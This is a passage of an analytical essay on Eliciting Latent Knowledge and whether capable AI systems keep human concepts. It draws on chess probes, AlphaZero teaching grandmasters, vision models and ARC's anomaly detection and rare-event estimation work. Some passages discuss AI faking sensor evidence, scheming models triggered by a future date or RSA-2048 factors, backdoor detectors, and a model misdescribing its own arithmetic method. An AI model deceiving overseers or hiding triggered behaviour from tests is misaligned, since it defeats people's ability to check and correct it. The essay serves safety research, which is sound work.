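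McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Unlike AlphaZero, Stockfish searches further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for a capture that is about to happen, while AlphaZero's network does account for it. Any chess player could follow this explanation for what looked like a failure to share a human concept.

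A probe may find something that merely accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself, and McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell which theirs had found. They considered changing one fact about a position to see how the network responded, but facts about a chess position are hard to change separately. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. This limitation matters a great deal for ELK because, in the vault, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" are also hard to separate until somebody tampers with the camera.

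In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues are much more pessimistic, concluding that AI systems become increasingly alien as they optimise for performance. They studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without search, and probed it for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18 (chance is 50%).

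Their experiment can't show that, because it compares layers within one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. Late layers must turn an assessment of the position into a move, and they may drop whatever they no longer need. A reporter could read the early layers instead. Lomasov and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary chess lost accuracy on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For knight outposts, the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from 84% to 72%. This suggests that probes may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, but the network also plays Chess960 much worse, so the drop isn't evidence that greater ability makes concepts stranger.

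### Ideas that grandmasters could learn

Probes for human concepts can't reveal knowledge that AlphaZero has learned but people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for that knowledge and then tried to teach it to people.

They started from pairs of continuations in AlphaZero's search, one that it preferred and one that it judged worse. Let *z*⁺ be the network's activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activations along the worse one. For each candidate concept they looked for a list of weights, *v*, that made

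‖*v*‖₁

as small as possible, subject to

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step of the two lines.

The first quantity is the sum of the sizes of the weights, so keeping it small limits the concept to a few of the network's activations. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong along the line AlphaZero chose as along the alternatives. The condition was reversed for concepts that a plan seemed designed to avoid.

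Schut and colleagues then tested whether each candidate concept was worth teaching. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This worked much better than training it on random positions. A small set of examples could improve it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They expected many candidates to be known ideas or patterns that applied to only one position, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

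To find which remaining concepts were new, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human games along 7,857, a difference of about 5%. They kept a concept if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions from human games. "New" therefore means better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, which is a weaker condition than being inconceivable to a human.

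Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
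| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and the grandmasters may just have learnt to look for stranger moves. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts.

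One puzzle gives some idea of the new knowledge. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which tempted Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. He went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to two of four.

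Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn strong habits about which ideas matter in which chess positions, while AlphaZero formed its own. If so, its new concepts are mostly unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, and people can learn at least some of them. That counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a mind with nothing in common with ours.

The AlphaZero experiment does much less to answer ARC. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, and they assumed that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations. Concepts that match human ones only in a messy way would have failed both conditions, so the experiment couldn't have found them. The students were grandmasters, among the best chess players alive, and Schut and colleagues still had trouble saying exactly what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. The grandmasters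 learnt to choose AlphaZero's moves more often, but this doesn't show that they could ask AlphaZero a question and trust the answer.

### Vision networks that match brains less well

The clearest measured decline in similarity between models and brains comes from image recognition. For years, networks that were better at naming objects in photographs also had internal activity that more closely matched brain activity in monkeys looking at the same photographs. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend has reversed.

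The first set of results comes from Brain-Score, a public benchmark. For each network, researchers fit a simple formula that predicts the firing of a monkey's neurons from the network's activity, then test it on new data. The best matches improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At that point, the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the match got worse.

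Linsley and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared hundreds of networks with recordings of neurons in monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. Of these, 111 networks were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also compared networks with people. Players of an online game highlighted the parts of a picture they thought most useful for recognising the object, and the researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. The closest match came from a network trained to resist images altered to fool it, which captured about half of the variation in what players highlighted. More accurate networks matched less well, and often relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks.

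This is evidence that networks can perform better without becoming more humanlike. But a match with neurons or highlighted pixels is only an indirect measure of a network's concepts. All of these networks had learnt to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories, which people chose, so each had some way of telling a dog from a cat. The evidence they used changed, but the same concept can be applied using different evidence, as when a detective identifies a burglar from a shoe print and a witness identifies him by his face.

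Unusual evidence could even help in the vault, because a predictor that picks up a faint reflection might detect that the diamond is gone when a person would be fooled. But the predictor's variable may track only the clue. If a variable responds to the watermark on stock photographs of diamonds, a reporter that relies on it will be wrong whenever there is a watermark without a diamond, or a diamond without a watermark.

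It is also unclear whether size causes the fall. Among the more accurate networks, neither the number of parameters nor the variety of training data explained which ones matched the monkeys better. Linsley and colleagues also partly reversed the change by training networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, which brought the networks closer to the monkeys' neurons too. Developers may therefore have some control over the drift, at least when they can describe the human strategy.

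### Features without a name

Networks trained on protein or DNA sequences provide a test closer to ARC's illustration, because they learn from data no human wrote. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou used sparse autoencoders to extract features from ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. They also found coherent features that matched nothing in the databases they checked.

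An unnamed feature of this kind could be alien, but there are more ordinary explanations. Biologists haven't annotated every protein, and Simon and Zou showed that some features could fill in annotations missing from a database. Other features might represent something biologists would recognise at once if somebody pointed it out. To find out, biologists can study what the proteins that activate a feature have in common. If they then understand the feature, they have learned something from the network, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. If they don't, they still won't know whether the feature is alien or whether they haven't looked long enough.

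### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Language models begin with human text, but developers now train many of them further by rewarding correct answers, whatever reasoning leads to them. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learnt to reason this way without first training on worked examples. Its written reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became more readable but performance dropped slightly. This is a small example of the loss of performance ARC expects when developers push a model towards human ways of thinking.

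Later that year, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. The model used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways that were hard to follow.

Strange wording is only weak evidence of strange concepts. People's private notes can be unreadable too, and training that doesn't reward clarity does little to make a model write clearly. The model might be using "vantage" as shorthand for something familiar. Fluent English can also come from a computation that nobody would recognise.

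Models can also reason without writing anything down. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a model to feed its own activations back in as the next input, instead of a word. On logic puzzles that required searching through many possibilities, this worked better than written reasoning, apparently because one activation could represent several possible next steps at once. It worked worse on school mathematics problems. The steps were still ordinary moves in the puzzle. So reasoning in activations removes a record that people can read and some of the pressure to reason in words, but it doesn't by itself make the reasoning alien.

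### Proofs that people can read

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. These proofs look like an ideal test of whether very capable systems think in human terms, because mathematicians can read them and see whether the ideas are familiar.

If the proof's ideas are familiar, known concepts were enough to reach the result, though people hadn't managed to combine them. If an idea is new but mathematicians can learn it, the proof resembles the grandmasters' puzzles. Either finding would weaken the claim that superhuman results require concepts people can't grasp.

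But neither would reveal how the system found the proof. Readers and proof-checking programs will reject a proof that isn't in the language of mathematics, so the finished text will consist of definitions and steps that people can follow, whatever went on inside the network. Similarly, a mathematician may find a theorem by picturing shapes and then publish a proof that contains only algebra.

Even in simple addition, the method a model uses can differ from the one it describes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave a readable explanation of the method children learn at school, in which one carries the 1, instead of the method it had used.

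Mathematics also has a safeguard, since anyone who doubts a proof can check it without knowing where it came from. The owner of the vault can't check a plan that way.

### Adding concepts and losing them

A network can move away from human concepts by gaining new ones or by losing old ones. Most of the evidence from very capable systems is about gains. AlphaZero found plans that grandmasters had missed, and ESM-2 has features that nobody has named. ARC's argument that gradient descent can learn things faster than science does also relies only on gains, since a network can learn new facts about proteins or transistors without losing the concept of a diamond.

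Gains in ability are enough to defeat human labellers, who can't spot an attack that relies on physics they don't know. But the reporter only has to output whether the diamond is in the room, and if the predictor still has a variable for that, the reporter can easily compute the honest answer. Training might still select the human simulator, but not because honest reporting requires a long translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

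A model would lack the concept "diamond" only if it lost old concepts, and there is much less evidence that this happens. In AlphaZero, probes predicted Stockfish's score for material imbalance less accurately from the later layers, but they could recover each side's piece count from every layer at every stage of training. The value the network assigned to the pieces seems to have changed, while it still represented which pieces were there. The piece count is the closer analogy to the diamond in ELK.

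Greater ability could still make an old concept unnecessary. Doctors once diagnosed "dropsy" in patients whose bodies swelled with fluid. As medicine improved, they replaced it with diagnoses of heart, kidney and liver disease, which are much better predictors of what will happen to the patient. A modern doctor doesn't reason about dropsy but could easily say who would have been diagnosed with it. If a predictor similarly replaced "diamond" with several finer categories, a short list would be enough to translate them back. ARC's worry applies only if the new variables match the old concept so poorly that no short translation exists.

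How likely a more capable predictor is to keep using human concepts depends partly on what it has to predict. If its footage shows thieves, the concept of a diamond will probably remain useful, because thieves treat a diamond differently from a piece of glass. If the footage only ever shows an undisturbed pedestal, the concept may be no more useful to a more capable network than to a weaker one.

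Researchers could test whether predictors lose human concepts as they become more capable by training a series of increasingly capable predictors on the same footage and measuring how hard it is to read the same simple facts from each. McGrath and colleagues did something similar over the course of AlphaZero's training, but chess is an unusually favourable case because the network's input specifies exactly where every piece stands. A predictor that learns from video has to work out that there is a diamond at all.

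## Weaker assumptions and methods that avoid translation

Researchers can plan for a predictor that has strange concepts without requiring a method that works for every ontology. They could assume that a few important concepts have short translations, or that the translation has a simple form. They could also train the predictor to keep using human concepts, or look for a method that doesn't need translation.

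### Translating only what safety requires

The vault's owner needs to know whether the diamond is there and whether she is safe and undeceived, but not how the predictor represents dust or air currents. A method could assume that the few variables she needs have short translations into human concepts, and assume nothing about the rest. ARC's narrow elicitation already restricts the questions, but it doesn't limit how much the variables behind the answers can differ from human concepts.

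Under this assumption, the direct translator can be short, and researchers would only need evidence that predictors keep a handful of concepts. The diamond's location is a good candidate. Whether the owner has been deceived is a worse candidate because it depends on how she thinks, but it still has to be included.

The list of questions might also be incomplete. Suppose it covers only the diamond, the cameras and the owner, and a plan fills the vault with poisonous gas while a guard is inside. The plan would pass even if the reporter answered every question correctly. Adding "is anyone hurt?" would catch that plan, but a strong search may find another gap.

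Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that translating a single variable, "goodness", to avoid gaps is always possible but useless, because anyone who could specify such a model would already know what people value in every situation.

### When the translation is a weighted sum

Lang and Forré also define a *linear ontology translation*. Let *ξ* be a complete course of events, λ̂(*ξ*) a list of how strongly each of the AI's features is present in it, and λ(*ξ*) the same list for the human's features. A linear translation is a fixed table of weights, Ψ, such that

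Ψ λ̂(*ξ*) = λ(*ξ*) for every possible *ξ*

Each human feature is then a weighted sum of the AI's features, and the weights never change.

In one of their examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button in one of the squares. The hand and button can be arranged in sixteen ways, and a detailed model counts the presses in each arrangement separately. A person doesn't care which way round the grid is, so she needs only three counts, for presses on the button, beside it and diagonally opposite it. Her count of presses on the button is

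*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄

where the four numbers are the model's counts for the arrangements with the hand on the button. Her other counts are sums of eight and four of the model's counts.

Researchers can look for weighted sums with simple probes, and many human concepts seem to be stored this way in current networks. But a predictor may hold the right information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Suppose it stores the diamond's position as a distance along a corridor, and the vault runs from 0 to 10 metres. "In the vault" should be 0 at −5 metres, 1 at 5 metres and 0 at 15 metres, and no multiple of the distance takes those values. If the predictor had a separate feature for each position, a weighted sum would be enough.

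A linear form doesn't favour honesty either, because "the owner thinks the diamond is there" may also be a weighted sum. Lang and Forré deal with human mistakes by modelling them. In an early experiment, evaluators approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can infer that the evaluators were approving of grasping.

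To do this, they need a second list, ε̂(*o*), of the features a person would believe present after seeing an observation *o*. The translation Ψ must convert these beliefs correctly too. Developers then look for values *r* that match people's feedback, and apply the same values to what really happens:

feedback(*o*) = ε̂(*o*) · *r*

value(*ξ*) = λ̂(*ξ*) · *r*

Ψ has to exist, but nobody has to find it. If the owner approves of faked footage, her approval counts as evidence that the diamond is there, but the plan still scores badly because the diamond is gone.

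People must notice each feature that matters at least some of the time. Suppose an evaluator scores valid code at 1, but scores a valid program at −4 when she spots a security hole in it. Developers can infer that she values a hole at −5, and can correct her score for another program whose hole she missed. If she never spots one, her feedback is consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one. The vault is an easier case, since the owner can recognise an empty pedestal even if she can't recognise every way of hiding that it is empty.

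The hardest part is building ε̂, which must share the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, weaker version of the AI. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model can imitate a mistaken person in its output while representing the truth internally, and this seems more likely the better truth probes work.

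### Training that keeps human concepts in use

Developers might instead prevent the predictor from forming concepts that are strange to humans, which would leave the reporter little to translate. This approach assumes that a predictor restricted to human concepts can still predict well enough to be useful. One reader sent the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a proposal to "force ontological compatibility", but ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered it.

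In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested a strict version with *concept bottleneck models*. These networks first estimate a list of human concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those estimates to give the final answer. They did about as well as ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays, and somewhat worse at identifying birds. Later work found that the exact values of the estimates can carry information unrelated to the named concepts, so even in this strict version the final answer may depend on more than those concepts.

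Limiting a predictor to concepts people know should weaken it more when more of its advantage comes from concepts they lack. Doctors had already listed the relevant signs of a damaged knee, but nobody could write such a list for a thief who uses physics unknown to humans. A predictor limited to known concepts would be easier to question, but it might miss the theft altogether.

A less demanding option is to let the predictor use any variables but train it to maintain some human ones too. It might then make its predictions without using the human variables. People would also have to label the examples, so the variable marked "diamond" might track whether the camera shows a diamond rather than whether one is there.

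### Explaining why the camera shows a diamond

The Alignment Research Center's main attempt to avoid translation is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Christiano described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Developers look for cases where the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for an unusual reason, rather than looking for its representation of "diamond".

Developers begin with situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predictor's forecasts for these situations share a pattern in which millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, different cameras show it from consistent angles, and it stays the same from frame to frame. Developers then search for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern, though people don't have to be able to read the explanation. In a predictor that simulates physics, it might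 be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a simpler predictor, it might be a built-in rule that objects persist.

When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, developers check whether the same explanation applies. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but now that is because the robber made a fake that reflects light in the same way. Christiano argues that even a copy with every atom in the right place would be an anomaly. Atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the robber caused a huge disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

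He suggests trying the idea in the Game of Life, with two sensors that each report whether one cell is alive. Whenever the second sensor comes on exactly 200 steps after the first in training, the cause is a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, travelling from the first sensor to the second. A detector should flag a case where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

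A real predictor will have many reasons for forecasting a safe diamond. Suppose nobody goes near the vault in 97% of the training cases, a lock stops the thief in 2.9%, and something unidentified accounts for the other 0.1%. Developers choose a number *ε* larger than the share of tampering that might have slipped into the data, say 0.5%. They consider every set of reasons that covers at least 1 − *ε* of the cases, here 99.5%, and reject a new plan if any of these sets fails to explain the predictor's forecast that the diamond will be safe. They would accept a plan that relies on the lock, because no set reaches 99.5% without it, but reject one that relies on the unidentified reason, because the other two cover 99.9%.

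This method doesn't need a dictionary. It doesn't matter how long the direct translator is, or whether the predictor has a single variable for the diamond. People only have to supply a collection of cases in which tampering is very rare, not label the difficult ones. But developers need to find the explanation with a reasonable amount of computation and separate its parts.

### Telling a new defence from tampering

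The ontology problem comes back when the AI protects the diamond in a new way. If the training cases contain no robberies, a clever defence is an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera, just as faked footage is. The concept "the diamond is safe" groups the new defence with the old cases and excludes the faked footage. A detector without that concept has to make the same distinction some other way.

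Christiano acknowledged this problem in 2022, and a reader of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* thought that wanting things done for unusual reasons was the typical important case. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. He finds it hard to believe that any detector would count this defense as normal and still flag tampering. He expected false alarms even when a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He admits that the disagreement may not mean much while nobody has a working algorithm.

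Christiano's suggested solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally the camera and the plate agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. This is still why they agree after a successful defence, even a new kind of defence, but after a theft they agree only because the robber has faked both. The detector would therefore have to explain the agreement between the sensors as well as each reading. This is a promising way to identify the diamond without a label, though it depends on details of the explanations that ARC hadn't worked out.

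A later proposal relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI carries out only half of a plan to fake two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. A half-completed honest plan may fail to prevent a theft, but both cameras will then show that the diamond is gone. Developers could remove some of a plan's actions and check whether the predictor forecasts that the cameras will contradict each other.

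Matolcsi likes the idea but lists several problems. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, although a good search might not need to try them all. If the AI hires people to fake the cameras, removing half of its own actions may not produce a contradiction. And if a robber attacks the cameras while the AI defends them, removing half of the AI's defensive actions leaves some cameras faked and others working, so the test would reject an honest plan. He says ARC had no solution to the last problem.

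He also considers an easier task, in which developers have a slow AI they trust and want to detect when a fast one would disagree with it. This defines what counts as an anomaly, but not how to find one without much computation. For example, a strong chess network and an exhaustive search of all possible games will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of that search.

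Experiments have mostly avoided the difficult distinction. Detectors can recognise backdoors and many of the mistakes planted in quirky models, but in these tests *normal* means whatever the researchers trained on. Even with this definition, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports detectors that did very well on some tasks but not on all.

### From the ELK prizes to a theory of explanation

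The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose this direction after its 2022 contest. Entrants didn't have to solve ELK in the worst case to win a prize. A proposal could win $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it, and $50,000 if it was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000, so nobody won the $50,000 prize. Some entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

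By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on explanations. Christiano thought mechanistic anomaly detection was a better target for experiments than ELK, because existing models already provide hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case fits one. It calls finding explanations the main technical risk, since there was no simple reason to think it would be possible.

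Nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights lead it to predict that objects persist, so ARC studied *heuristic arguments*, which are weaker than proofs. They treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. A heuristic argument can be wrong, but a better one can correct it.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi objects that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of facts about the world, and an explanation of its weights has to take those facts as given. But if researchers may also take "the model behaves nicely when asked" as given, the explanation could leave out the deception they are looking for. He didn't see how to decide which facts researchers may take as given.

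A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes, taking only facts about its data as given. It prefers simpler facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes very few parameters to state, to ones like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but ARC hasn't yet shown that it can separate facts about the data from facts about the network in a realistic case. The researcher also said that the change makes ARC's agenda look much more ambitious.

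### Estimating rare catastrophes from the weights

ARC also wants to use explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. If a model does so once in 100,000 inputs, a developer who tests 10,000 will see no catastrophe about 90% of the time. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that looking inside the model is more promising than testing its outputs.

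The current plan depends on the *matching sampling principle*. The Alignment Research Center's average-case version is that, for any network architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator should do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. A mechanistic estimator is roughly one that works without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

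ARC illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimates with numbers below 2³⁰. Give each number a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, for a total of 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate initially presumes that the scores average zero and are independent of each other. The checks then change only 1,000 terms in a sum of about a billion, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better here. A deceptive model could pass every test, and a mechanistic estimate wouldn't treat those passes as evidence about untested inputs.

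ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling, but this result holds only on average over random weights. A trained network has structure that random weights lack, and the estimator would need extra information about that structure. ARC hopes to collect this information by observing the network during training, because the finished weights could in theory be too scrambled for anyone to learn anything useful from them. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

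No step in this plan translates the network's variables into human ones. But the plan postpones part of the ontology problem, because the estimator needs a definition of catastrophe and ARC says it has recently spent very little time on what to align a model to. ARC recognises that making the world good differs from making the user think it is good, which is the same difference as that between the direct translator and the human simulator.

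Matolcsi doubts that the estimates will be accurate enough. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he asks how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He also repeats an example of Christiano's in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factorise today. Those factors would have almost no chance of appearing in any set of test inputs that developers can describe, so the estimated risk would be too small to train against.

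ARC's usual answer is that it needs to know the probabilities only as well as the model does. Matolcsi replies that extracting a scheming model's own estimate of when it will see its signal itself requires solving ELK. I find no answer to that in ARC's plan, though Matolcsi left ARC before most of the recent work.

There is little experimental evidence. ARC's first empirical paper, announced in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce a rare word. Matolcsi points out that the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, which tries inputs likely to produce the word and then corrects for having chosen them. The experiments were early and used models with one to four layers, so they are only weak evidence against the approach.

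ARC has mostly put mechanistic anomaly detection on hold. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author can't say how the method would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

### Whether the record supports the strict requirement

The strict requirement would seem wise if a method that worked on ordinary models had later failed because of a strange ontology. It would seem misguided if ARC had rejected a method that later worked on very capable models, or if someone had proved that no competitive method could meet the requirement. None of these has clearly happened.

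Five years without a solution is some evidence that the problem is too hard, but a small group did most of the work and changed its approach more than once. The lack of a solution is stronger evidence against the optimistic forecasts Christiano made in 2021.

The worst-case requirement has helped generate ideas, and it led ARC to mechanistic anomaly detection. Other researchers have built detectors that work on some existing models but don't meet ARC's standard.

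Although ARC has moved to average-case estimates, it still wants an estimator that a deceptive model can't fool, and it treats random networks as a first step. But it has narrowed its promises. The 2026 reply to Matolcsi says the agenda is meant to show how to align AI systems in the current paradigm, but doesn't guarantee that this will cover every system those AIs might go on to build.

The new plan is also easier to test. In 2025, ARC might have treated the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact that a network had learnt. It now expects to calculate from the network's weights how much losing a queen reduces its chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out many games. Because the rules of chess are completely known, ARC couldn't blame a failure on unexplained facts about the outside world.
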